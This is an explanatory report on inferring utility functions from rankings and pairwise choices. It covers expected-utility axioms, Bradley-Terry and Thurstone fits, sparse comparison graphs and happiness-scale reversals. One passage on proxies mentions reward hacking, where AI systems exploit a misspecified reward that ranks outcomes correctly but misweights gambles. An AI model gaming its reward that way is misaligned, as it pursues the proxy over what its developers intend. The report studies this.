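# Inferring an agent's utility function from rankings: what partial or contradictory data hide, and what this means for reading the objectives of AI systems

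## What does a ranking say about a utility function?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent likes better. An outcome can be anything the agent might compare with something else, such as a holiday, a state of the world, or an answer to a question. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers, and philosophers use them to state what consistent choice requires. AI researchers use them to train systems on what people prefer and, more recently, to work out what the systems themselves prefer. Nobody observes the function directly, so researchers infer it from a ranking or from answers to questions of the form "A or B?". The inferred function therefore reflects both the agent and the method, and the two can't be separated by looking at the numbers alone.

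Economists once thought of utility as an amount of pleasure, so utility numbers would have described something in a person's mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody had an accurate way to measure such amounts, and argued that social scientists should restrict themselves to comparisons. His objection reversed the order of explanation, so that tea has a higher utility than coffee because a person prefers it, rather than the person preferring tea because it gives more utility.

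### From an order to numbers

A preference relation records which outcomes in a set an agent considers at least as good as which others. If the agent considers A at least as good as B, but not B at least as good as A, it prefers A. If it considers each at least as good as the other, it is indifferent. Preferences are complete when, for every two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive when an agent that considers A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also considers A at least as good as C.

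Neither completeness nor transitivity is obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) asks whether anyone should be able to compare a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people live to sixty. Transitivity has a better-known defence, the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less. This is a reason to avoid such preferences, but it hardly proves that nobody has them.

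When an agent's preferences over a finite set of outcomes are complete and transitive, a utility function that represents them always exists and can be built by counting. Each outcome's score is the number of outcomes, including itself, that it is at least as good as. For example, if the agent ranks A first, is indifferent between B and C, and ranks D last, then A scores 4, B and C score 3 each, and D scores 1.

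Why does this work in general? Take any X that is at least as good as Y. By transitivity X is also at least as good as everything in Y's count, so its score cannot be lower. If the agent strictly prefers X, the score is higher by at least one, since X belongs to its own count and not to Y's. Completeness guarantees that every pair falls under one of these cases. The converse holds too. Of any two numbers one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so preferences with a gap or a cycle in them cannot match any assignment of numbers exactly. (With infinitely many outcomes the existence of a utility function takes further conditions.)

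The scores 4, 3, 3, 1 are only one way to represent this ranking, however. The scores 100, 2, 2, −7 represent it equally well, as does any other list that puts A highest, B level with C, and D lowest. Utility of this kind is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters, so the size of the gap between 100 and 2 is arbitrary.

Arithmetic on ordinal utilities can give arbitrary results, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. One gamble gives an even chance of two outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of two outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, so the new numbers represent the agent's unchanged preferences just as well. But the averages are now 3 and 5, so the second gamble looks better.

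### What lotteries add

A ranking of outcomes does not contain the information needed to give meaning to the gaps between utilities. In 1926, Frank Ramsey suggested getting this information by asking about lotteries, which are options that yield different outcomes with stated probabilities. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed the idea in 1944.

Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. She can choose either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. She will take Bangkok if the chance of Cardiff is tiny and the lottery if it is nearly 100%, so she is indifferent at some chance in between. Suppose that chance is 75%. If we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok's utility must be 0.75, because the lottery is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0. If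 she were instead indifferent at 10%, Bangkok's utility would be 0.1, barely above Amsterdam's on this scale.

The calculation assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility, meaning the utility of each prize multiplied by its probability and summed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed what her preferences must be like for that assumption to hold. Four conditions, or axioms, are enough:

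- Completeness, now over lotteries as well as sure outcomes.
- Transitivity, likewise.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the order, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then swapping A for B inside a larger lottery, with everything else the same, never makes that lottery worse.

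An agent chooses as if maximising expected utility for some function u if and only if its preferences meet all four. The theorem fixes u except for the choice of zero and the size of a unit, and utility of this kind is called cardinal. If Amsterdam is at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has to be at 4, which is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. Temperature works the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but if today's rise was twice yesterday's on one scale, it was also twice yesterday's on the other.

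Continuity may sound too strong (who would risk death for ten dollars?), but people do cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence has fared worse against actual behaviour. In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais described pairs of lotteries like these, in which someone draws one ticket out of a hundred:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
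| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because they do not want to risk a sure $2,400, and also prefer L3 to L4, because the money is far from sure either way and L3 has the larger prize. No utility function fits both choices. If the utility of $0 is zero, preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and preferring L3 to L4 requires it to be smaller. People have long disagreed about whether choosing this way is a mistake. Either way, real people's answers about lotteries may not fit one utility function, even with careful questioning.

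Even a perfect set of lottery answers does not establish a common unit of utility between agents, though readers of utility tables tend to assume one. Two travellers could both be indifferent at 75%, even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. Comparing one agent's 0.75 with another's therefore requires a further assumption, whether the agents are people or AI models.

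### The same ranking, opposite choices

A ranking without data on choices between lotteries can leave open whether an agent should take a gamble. If an agent ranks A over B and B over C, its utilities for A, B and C could be (1, 0.9, 0) or (1, 0.1, 0). Suppose it must choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 under both functions. B is worth 0.9 under the first function, so the agent should choose B, but only 0.1 under the second, so it should gamble.

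The two functions imply opposite choices whenever the chance of getting A is between 0.1 and 0.9, not only at even odds. If p is that chance, the gamble is worth p under both functions, so it beats B when p is above 0.9 under the first function and above 0.1 under the second. More rankings of the same three outcomes would not show which function is right, because any utility for B strictly between 0 and 1 fits the order A over B over C, however many times the agent confirms it.

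The order is enough for someone who only picks the best item from a list. The sizes of the gaps between items matter when someone uses the utility function to weigh a risk, average over cases or trade a loss in one place against a gain in another, and most real decisions involve at least one of these.

### What people say, what they do, and what stands in for both

So far, this report has used "preference" for two kinds of evidence. Stated preferences are what an agent says it prefers when asked. Revealed preferences are what its choices in a concrete situation suggest it prefers. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but they continued to infer preferences from choices.

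A person's answers and choices can both misrepresent her preferences. Her answers may reflect a wish for privacy or status, or she may be playing a part. For choices, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who is offered the last apple in the basket or nothing, and politely takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Someone who saw only this choice would conclude that Erna prefers no dessert to an apple.

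If preference just means choice, and the agent has to choose, its preferences are automatically complete. An agent with no view about A and B still picks one, and that choice counts as a preference.

AI research has inherited both kinds of evidence, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, the numerical score that a system is supposed to maximise, from what people do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback infers one largely from people's direct comparisons of two outputs. Both assume that a utility or reward function describes the person well enough. When the agent is itself a machine, it may not have any preferences behind its choices. According to the encyclopedia, machines have none, and we can speak only of preferences reconstructed from choice. We can ask whether those reconstructed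 preferences predict anything without settling whether machines have preferences.

A function inferred in any of these ways is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Exam marks are a proxy for what pupils know. They work reasonably well until a school starts teaching to the exam, and then marks rise without any gain in knowledge. This is known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England. He wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, quoted in Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when policymakers use it for control. The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits that wording to Keith Hoskin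 and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

A proxy reward can rank outcomes correctly and still lead an AI system to choose badly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit flawed rewards, counts a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the order given by the developers' true objective. If that order covers only sure outcomes, a proxy that gives A, B and C utilities of (1, 0.1, 0) would not count as misspecified when the true utilities are (1, 0.9, 0). Yet a system acting on the proxy would give up a certain B for an even chance of A or C, a gamble that is worse than B under the true utilities.

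### A recipe and its missing step

We can read the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a procedure for measuring an agent's utility function. We list the possible outcomes and ask the agent to compare them until we can sort them from worst to best. We then set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. To place each outcome in between on this scale, we find the lottery over the worst and best outcomes that the agent considers exactly as good, as with Bangkok.

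Listing every outcome is already a problem outside toy examples, because the list has to include outcomes that nobody has thought of, and some of those may be better than any that people have thought of. Sorting the list is more manageable. Putting a thousand outcomes in order takes at least about 8,500 well-chosen comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 499,500. But efficient sorting infers the results of most comparisons from the few it makes, so one wrong answer can put an outcome far from where it belongs.

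Most people give up at calibration. Locating one outcome to within a percentage point takes about seven lottery questions if each halves the remaining range, so a thousand outcomes need roughly another 7,000. For example, would you take a mediocre job for certain, or a 62% chance of the best life on the list and a 38% chance of the worst? What about 63%? Few people have stable answers to such questions. Allais's lotteries suggest that even stable answers might be inconsistent, so calibrating against a different pair of prizes could produce different utilities.

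Researchers therefore usually skip the lotteries and fit a random utility model to the comparisons. This model treats each choice as the result of underlying values plus some random error, and a computer finds the values that make the observed choices most likely. The method takes little effort, tolerates mistakes in the choices, and returns a decimal number for every outcome.

It also drops the only step in the recipe that measured how far apart the outcomes are in utility. Calibration hardly needs the sorting step, because once the agent has identified the worst and best outcomes, its lottery answers place all the others on the scale, which also gives their order. A ranking alone doesn't give the distances, as A, B and C showed. A fitted function looks just like a calibrated one on the page, and how far anyone can trust it depends on three questions. Where do the numbers come from if the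 agent only gave comparisons? What does the model fill in where the agent was never asked or has no preference to report? And what happens to the contradictions when the agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A, but the model must still return one number for each?

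## Where do the numbers come from when choices are turned into a scale?

When an agent gives only comparisons, a fitting method estimates the distances between outcomes from how consistently the agent chooses between them. The method puts A and B far apart if the agent picks A 99 times out of 100, and close together if it picks A only 55 times. Most of this fitting uses one of two models. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published one in 1927, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the other in 1952.

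### Value plus noise

Both models assume that each outcome has a fixed value u, and that the agent perceives this value plus a random error each time it considers the outcome. The agent picks A over B when

u(A) + error(A) > u(B) + error(B),

or in other words when error(B) − error(A) is smaller than u(A) − u(B). How often that happens depends on the distribution of the errors. In the simplest version of Thurstone's model they are independent and normal, with the same standard deviation s. The difference between two such errors is also normal, with standard deviation s√2, so

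P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / s√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

The Bradley-Terry model follows from the same story if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two of those has a logistic distribution, and the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

We can also write this in terms of odds. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) gives each competitor a positive strength w = e^u, so A beats B with probability w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)). If A is nine times as strong as B, it wins nine times for every loss, and their values u differ by ln 9, about 2.2.

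Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, treat the two as one model, P = F(gap/σ). F is the link function, the curve that turns a difference in value into a probability of choice, and σ is the amount of noise. Adding 10 to every value leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the zero is arbitrary. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every value along with the noise also leaves them unchanged, and researchers usually set the noise to 1. A language model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its answers are, acts as this unit. For a one-word answer, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of A against B, so every gap on the logistic scale doubles as well. A model with wider gaps than another may simply be answering less randomly.

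To find the best-fitting values, a computer minimises a loss, which adds up, over all the choices, how improbable the model considered each one:

loss = −Σ log F(u(chosen) − u(rejected)).

With the logistic curve each term is log(1 + e^−(u(chosen) − u(rejected))), and developers use this same loss when they train reward models on human comparisons. For a single pair, the loss is lowest at the gap where the curve gives the observed frequency:

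| How often the agent picks A over B | Gap, logistic curve | Gap, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 |

Large gaps on the scale depend on very few answers. If an agent goes from picking one option over another 50% of the time to 90%, 400 choices in every thousand change, and the utility gap under a logistic model grows by 2.2. Going from 99% to 99.9% changes only nine choices in every thousand, but the gap grows by 2.3.

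### An agent that never contradicts itself

If the agent picks A over B ten times out of ten, the logistic curve gives a loss per choice of 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches zero, so no finite gap fits best. This is why Shah and colleagues need an upper bound on the values. They prove that without one, the worst-case error of any estimate is infinite, because very small probabilities are hard to estimate.

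Software returns a finite number anyway. It may penalise large values, which is known as regularisation, or stop the search before the gap has grown very far. For the same ten choices, the fitted gap is 1.2 if the penalty is the square of the gap, 2.8 with a tenth of that penalty, and 4.7 with a hundredth.

A longer list has the same problem, since a finite fit exists only when reversals link the whole list together. Suppose we ask an agent about each pair of outcomes equally often, and it always ranks A over B over C. It then chooses A over B exactly as often as B over C, so any fit that treats the outcomes alike puts B halfway between A and C. Agents with true utilities of (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0) both come out as (1, 0.5, 0).

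Similarly, when a neural network trains for 20,000 steps on error-free comparisons of a sorted list, its loss falls close to zero and its utilities rise by nearly equal amounts from one outcome to the next. The reason is easier to see in a simpler fit that stores one value per outcome, all starting at zero. The first training step moves each value in proportion to that outcome's wins minus its losses. With five outcomes, these differences are +4, +2, 0, −2 and −4, so the values are evenly spaced. Later steps spread the values further apart but keep the spacing close to even.

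The spacing therefore mostly reflects rank, which depends on what else the researcher put on the list. If we add three outcomes that fall between A and B, B drops from 0.5 to about 0.2 on a scale from C to A. The agent's preferences among A, B and C have not changed, but a gamble with a 35% chance of A (and otherwise C) now scores above B instead of below it.

### Two curves, two decisions

When an agent sometimes contradicts itself, the model can estimate the gaps between options from how often the agent picks each one, but the estimates still depend on the curve. Suppose an agent picks A over B 99% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. The logistic curve gives gaps of 4.60 and 2.20. If we put C at 0 and A at 1, B lies at 2.20 / 6.79, or about 0.32. The normal curve gives gaps of 2.33 and 1.28, which put B at about 0.36.

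Whether this agent should give up B for a 34% chance of A, with C otherwise, depends on which curve is used. The gamble is worth 0.34 on either scale, which is more than B is worth under the logistic curve but less than B is worth under the normal one. Both curves fit the two frequencies perfectly.

The third pair can be used to test which curve fits better. Under the logistic curve, the odds multiply along the chain, so the odds of choosing A over C should be 99 × 9 = 891 to 1, and the agent should pick C about once in 892 comparisons. Under the normal curve, it should do so about once in 6,500. In 10,000 repetitions, we would expect about eleven reversals under the logistic curve and one or two under the normal curve. In 500 repetitions, the most likely count is zero under both. Away from the extremes, the curves are hard to tell apart with the amounts of data people normally collect, because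 after rescaling they never differ by more than about one percentage point.

A successful test would not settle the matter either, because these are only two of the possible curves. Suppose the agent picks A over C 99.9% of the time. We can draw a rising curve through 90%, 99% and 99.9% whenever the gap from A to B is wider than the gap from B to C. Without an assumption about the curve's shape, we can therefore infer from the three frequencies only that B lies between 0 and 0.5. More outcomes would narrow the range if one curve holds for every pair.

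If the noise can differ between pairs, choices don't determine even the order of the options. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) points out that choices reveal nothing about preferences without some assumption about the noise. Suppose an agent comparing X with Y perceives X as better by 1 on 60% of occasions, and Y as better by 2 on the other 40%. It picks X most of the time, but on average Y is worth 0.2 more. Assumptions about noise have changed conclusions in practice. The paper cites a data set on risky choices, analysed by Buschena and Zilberman in 2000, which favoured alternatives to expected utility when the noise was assumed to be equal across choices. When the noise was allowed to vary, no alternative did better than expected utility.

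The 34% gamble also relied on the assumption that a scale built from choices between sure outcomes applies to lotteries. Only asking the agent about lotteries could confirm this, and the agent might be indifferent between B and a 60% chance of A.

### Does frequency measure strength?

There is good evidence that people choose more consistently when the options are further apart. When experimenters ask which of two lights is brighter, people make fewer mistakes the more the lights differ. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues consider this perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. It also holds for matters of taste such as favourite colours, where researchers use ratings to measure how far apart the options are.

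The most relevant evidence for utility comes from an experiment that Mosteller and Nogee published in 1951. They offered people bets to take or pass, and treated a bet that someone took about half the time as one that person was indifferent to. From those bets they calculated utilities for some sums of money, and they interpolated the rest. In the remaining bets, people chose the option with the higher utility more often when the difference in utility was larger. This result didn't follow from an assumed link function, because the utilities came from points of indifference. So the frequency of a choice rose with strength of preference, at least among choices of one kind.

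The models are also convenient. With either curve, the likelihood has no false peaks where a computer could get stuck, and Shah and colleagues prove that the resulting estimates are as accurate as any method can achieve, up to a constant factor. They also show that the error shrinks at the same rate with comparisons as with numerical scores, although a comparison seems to carry far less information. A researcher can therefore choose whichever question people answer with less noise. The proofs assume that the curve and the amount of noise are known. A fitted model can also predict choices between pairs that nobody has asked about, and the exact spacing may hardly matter to someone who only wants those predictions.

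How often an agent repeats a choice doesn't depend only on how much it cares. It also depends on many other things, including how easy the options are to compare. Suppose a traveller picks Cardiff over Bangkok 60% of the time, and Cardiff with a free coffee over Cardiff without one 99% of the time. The logistic model then gives the coffee more than ten times the utility difference between the two cities. It also predicts that she will pick Cardiff with coffee over Bangkok 99.3% of the time. A more likely figure is about 60%, since a coffee does little to settle a hard choice between cities.

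A split near 50% can likewise mean that two outcomes are almost equal in value, or that they differ in so many ways that the agent weighs them differently each time. When the choice is between two careers, the second explanation seems at least as likely. Habit causes the opposite error, making a weak preference look strong. Someone who always orders the same dish seems to prefer it very strongly, but she might not mind at all if the restaurant ran out of it.

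The frequencies may come from more than one agent. If 90% of a group slightly prefer A and 10% would hate it, pooling their choices puts A well ahead, because the scale reflects how many people are on each side rather than how strongly they feel.

Some models use the frequencies without turning them into distances. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) arranges these models by how much they assume. Strong stochastic transitivity requires only an order in which a higher item beats any third item at least as often as a lower item does. The coffee example breaks even this rule. Cardiff with coffee beats plain Cardiff 99% of the time, so it should beat Bangkok, which ranks below plain Cardiff, at least as often, but it doesn't. The example still satisfies the weakest rule, that a higher item beats a lower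 one at least half the time, but that rule allows only a ranking, not a scale.

Rastogi and colleagues also converted people's numerical ratings into comparisons and found that their distribution differed significantly from that of comparisons people made directly. This counts against assuming that a direct comparison just reports which item a person would rate higher, though it doesn't show which method comes closer to what people value.

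Response times may help, because people tend to take longer over close decisions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if an agent picks X more than half the time, and its choices of Y are not much faster than its choices of X, then X has the higher value whatever the shape of the noise. In the 60/40 example above, the agent perceives a large difference whenever it picks Y, so it would pick Y too quickly to meet this condition, and we would rightly draw no conclusion about which option has the higher value.

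### Averages on a scale that only has an order

Economists have argued about a closely related problem in happiness research. Surveys ask people whether they are, for example, "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". Researchers code the answers as 1, 2 and 3, or fit a normal distribution of underlying happiness to them, and then compare averages across groups.

Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that survey answers almost never contain enough information to tell which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose happiness is normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3 in the second. Now replace each person's happiness h with e^h. Everyone keeps their place in the order, and if the boundaries between the answer boxes are converted the same way,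 everyone ticks the same box. But the averages are now about 2.0 and 2.3, so the second group is happier on average instead of the first, even though the survey answers fit both scales equally well.

Such a reversal is possible whenever the two groups differ in spread, as real groups almost always do. Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research with transformations they considered plausible. Their companion set of empirical results, also titled *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, covers findings such as the U-shaped relation between happiness and age and the effects of marriage, children and disability.

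In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) reply that most reversals require people to use the scale in strange ways. They re-examine one of Bond and Lang's cases, the Easterlin paradox, which holds that long-run economic growth does not raise average happiness. In American data from 1973 to 2006, growth was associated with fewer people being "very happy" and fewer being "not too happy". When these answers and the middle one, "pretty happy", were coded 1, 2 and 3 from least to most happy, average happiness fell slightly with growth. It rose instead if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" was more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", which is not an absurd ratio. However, the rise was never statistically significant, even when the upper step shrank to nothing. Bond and Lang did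 find a significant reversal, mainly because their method also lets happiness vary with income among people who give the same answer.

Kaiser and Vendrik derive a general test from this. Recoding the answers can reverse a result only if the effect is positive at some parts of the scale and negative at others, so a researcher can split the answers at each boundary in turn and check whether the sign stays the same. In German survey data, they found that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they examined.

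Others have looked for quantities that do not depend on the scale. *Robust ranking of happiness outcomes* recommends comparing medians, since the person in the middle stays in the middle under any change of scale that preserves order. Medians can rank groups, but they cannot show whether a large gain for a few people outweighs a small loss for many. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) uses response times to avoid contested assumptions about the distribution of happiness. Its analysis of survey data clearly rejects increasing marginal happiness but not decreasing marginal happiness.

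Kaiser and Lepinteur present the broadest evidence so far in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025). They asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to place the points of a life-satisfaction scale along a line, spaced as they had imagined them when answering. On a measure that runs from 0 for equal spacing to 1 for a single jump, the average was about 0.17, so people's scales were only moderately uneven. Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 73 published papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the results could change sign under some order-preserving recoding of the scale, and about 25% could under a plausible one. Precisely estimated effects mostly kept their sign.

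The relative sizes of effects were much less robust. Unemployment reliably lowered life satisfaction and income reliably raised it, but the amount of income needed to make up for losing a job varied substantially, even among plausible spacings. Anyone who uses a fitted utility function to trade one outcome against another relies on this kind of ratio between effects.

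## What goes wrong when the ranking is partial?

The examples so far have mostly used short lists and asked the agent about every pair. A researcher with a thousand outcomes won't cover every pair, so most comparisons will be missing. Some outcomes will be missing altogether because nobody thought of them. Other answers will be recorded where the agent had no preference, because the question forced it to choose. The fitted utilities look equally precise in all these cases.

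Asking more questions fills in missing comparisons, but it can't cover an outcome nobody has thought of. When the agent has no preference, forcing it to choose again only makes the fitted value look more certain.

### Comparisons nobody asked for

A comparison graph has a dot for each outcome and a line between any two outcomes that the agent has compared. If the graph has separate pieces, the data give no evidence about how an outcome in one piece compares with an outcome in another. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, point out that collecting more comparisons of the same pairs will not fix this.

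Suppose an agent picks a malaria cure over a tuberculosis cure in 75 choices out of 100, and chocolate ice cream over vanilla in 75 out of 100. Nobody asks it to compare a cure with an ice cream. The logistic curve puts both gaps at 1.10, and the likelihood depends only on those two gaps, so all three rows of this table fit the data equally well:

| | Malaria cure | Tuberculosis cure | Chocolate | Vanilla |
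|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups level | 0.55 | −0.55 | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| Cures far above | 100.55 | 99.45 | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| Ice cream far above | 0.55 | −0.55 | 100.55 | 99.45 |

Software with a small penalty on squared values will return the first row, because its values are the smallest. In that row, chocolate ice cream has the same utility as the malaria cure, and the model predicts that the agent would choose chocolate over the tuberculosis cure 75% of the time. The mistake is obvious here, but it would be hard to spot if the outcomes were two sets of unfamiliar policies.

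Each connected piece of the graph has its own arbitrary level. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) explains that the values need one extra condition for each piece. A penalty on squared values supplies all of these conditions at once.

In *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, Glickman (2026) describes how a researcher can add imaginary contests to the data instead of penalising large values. Each member of every pair gets a fraction δ of a win against the other. For small gaps, this has nearly the same effect as the penalty. In the example, it amounts to pretending that the agent compared each cure with each ice cream and split its answers evenly. These invented ties alone determine the relative level of the two groups.

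The researcher can choose δ by deciding how much a single win should count for. If one win out of one should mean a 75% chance of winning again, δ is 0.5, and if it should mean a 99% chance, δ is 1/98.

Joining the groups with a few real comparisons may not be enough. In 1957 Lester Ford gave the exact condition under which the Bradley-Terry model has a single, finite best fit (once we fix the zero). The condition is that, however we divide the outcomes into two groups, the agent has picked something in each group over something in the other at least once. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, express the same condition using arrows. If we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every choice, we must be able to get from any outcome to any other by following arrows.

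A sensible agent will pick the cure over the ice cream every time. The graph is now connected, but the arrows between the groups all run the same way, so the best fit puts the cures infinitely far above the ice creams. The data give us the order of the two groups but not the distance between them. Wu and colleagues suggest analysing such groups separately. Alternatively, we can add outcomes in between, close enough in value that the agent sometimes reverses its choice between neighbouring outcomes, all the way from the ice creams up to the cures.

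A researcher can check Ford's condition only after collecting the answers. Bong and Rinaldo derive a condition under which answers not yet collected are likely to satisfy Ford's. Their condition depends on which pairs the researcher asks about and how far apart the compared outcomes are.

### Which pairs matter most?

The choice of pairs also affects accuracy when a finite fit exists. Shah and colleagues worked out how the total squared error grows with the number of outcomes d and the number of comparisons n. In the worst case it grows as d²/n if the comparisons cover all pairs evenly. The same rate holds if the researcher compares every outcome with a single reference outcome, which for a thousand outcomes takes only 999 different pairs. (The reference had better be middling, since a finite fit requires every other outcome to both beat it and lose to it.)

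With d outcomes and n comparisons, the error grows at least as fast as d³/n if the agent compares each outcome only with its neighbours in a line, or if only one pair links two groups that are each thoroughly compared internally. Keeping the same accuracy when going from 100 outcomes to 1,000 therefore takes about 100 times as many comparisons under a good design and at least 1,000 times as many under either of these bad ones. A researcher might plausibly use either bad design, since comparisons between neighbours are the close calls and a single shared question is an easy way to join two surveys.

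Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error for each pair separately, by treating the graph as an electrical network. Each comparison acts as a one-ohm resistor between two outcomes. Resistances add up along a chain, while alternative routes lower the total. If R is the resultant resistance between two outcomes, the error in their fitted gap is at most about

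√(R log d) + (log d)² / λ,

up to a constant factor, where λ measures how well the whole graph hangs together. The result assumes that the true values stay within a fixed range and that λ grows fast enough with d.

For example, take two groups of fifty outcomes, all about equally good. The agent compares every pair within each group ten times, and one pair across the groups ten times. Of these 24,510 choices, only the ten across groups determine how the two groups compare. Within a group, R is 0.004 and the standard error of a fitted gap is about 0.13. Between most outcomes in different groups, R is 0.108 and the standard error is about 0.66. An error of that size would make the model predict that the agent chooses one outcome 66% of the time when the true rate is 50%.

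A table of utilities hides this, especially if it gives a margin of error for each outcome rather than for each pair of outcomes. Those margins also depend on where the researcher sets the zero point. Wu and colleagues found that fixing a rarely compared outcome's score at zero can make all the other scores more uncertain. They recommend making the scores sum to zero, which minimises the sum of their variances.

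### When do the answers settle the preference?

In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) ask when an experimenter who keeps collecting an agent's choices will eventually recover the agent's true preference, without assuming any particular link function. The agent has to pick one option even when indifferent, so picking A over B doesn't show that the agent strictly prefers A. Any set of choices is therefore consistent with the agent being indifferent among all the options.

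To rule this out, Chambers and colleagues require local strictness: whenever Bob finds x at least as good as y, he must strictly prefer some option very close to x to some option very close to y. Preferences over bundles of goods usually meet this condition, because adding a little to x makes it strictly better. The set of preferences that Alice considers must also be closed, meaning that a sequence of preferences in the set cannot converge to one outside it. Her questions must eventually include options arbitrarily close to every possible option, and must compare every pair of the options she uses. Then, as Bob's answers accumulate, any preferences in the set that fit them converge on a single preference.

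If Bob also makes mistakes, Alice draws her options at random from the whole range and chooses the preference that disagrees with the fewest of his answers. This works as long as Bob picks the option he prefers more than half the time and Alice almost never offers him a pair he is indifferent between. The first requirement excludes agents like the one in the previous section, which picked X 60% of the time although Y was worth more on average.

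The result doesn't cover a plain list of four outcomes. Nothing on the list is very close to a malaria cure, so local strictness fails. Local strictness can hold for lotteries over the same outcomes, because probabilities vary continuously, and Chambers and colleagues apply their results to expected utility. So lotteries offer a route to recovery that the bare ranking lacks. But the theorem assumes that preferences are complete (though not that they are transitive), so it doesn't help detect that Bob has no preference between two options.

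### Outcomes nobody listed

Suppose Bob prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1, and Alice asks him about many of them but never about 0 itself. After any finite number of questions, there is a smallest number she has asked about. Chambers and colleagues describe a utility function that starts at its maximum at 0, falls to its minimum before reaching that smallest number, and rises back to its maximum at 1. It fits all of Bob's answers, yet it rates 0, his least favourite number, as highly as 1, his favourite. If Alice asks about more numbers above 0, a similar function with the drop closer to 0 will still fit. To exclude such functions, Alice has to assume something about how Bob values options she hasn't asked about.

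A model that stores a separate value for each outcome has no basis for scoring a new one, so it must use a default, as chess rating systems do when they give newcomers a standard starting score. A neural network can do better by using similarities between the new outcome and those already ranked. For example, if someone has ranked holidays of one, two and four days, the network can safely guess where a three-day holiday would rank.

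Suppose someone has ranked every holiday length from one day to fourteen and always prefers the longer one. The functions u = t and u = t − t²/40, where t is the number of days, both reproduce her ranking. For sixty days, which she didn't rank, the first gives 60, higher than for any length she ranked, and the second gives −30, far below its value for a single day. We can't tell from her ranking whether she would get homesick on a holiday that long.

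Even if two outcomes are ranked, we can't work out the utility of getting both by adding their utilities together. A left shoe and a right shoe may each be worth almost nothing alone, while the pair is worth a lot. Under expected utility, an even chance of one shoe or the other is worth the average of the two, but this rule covers only gambles between the shoes, not having both.

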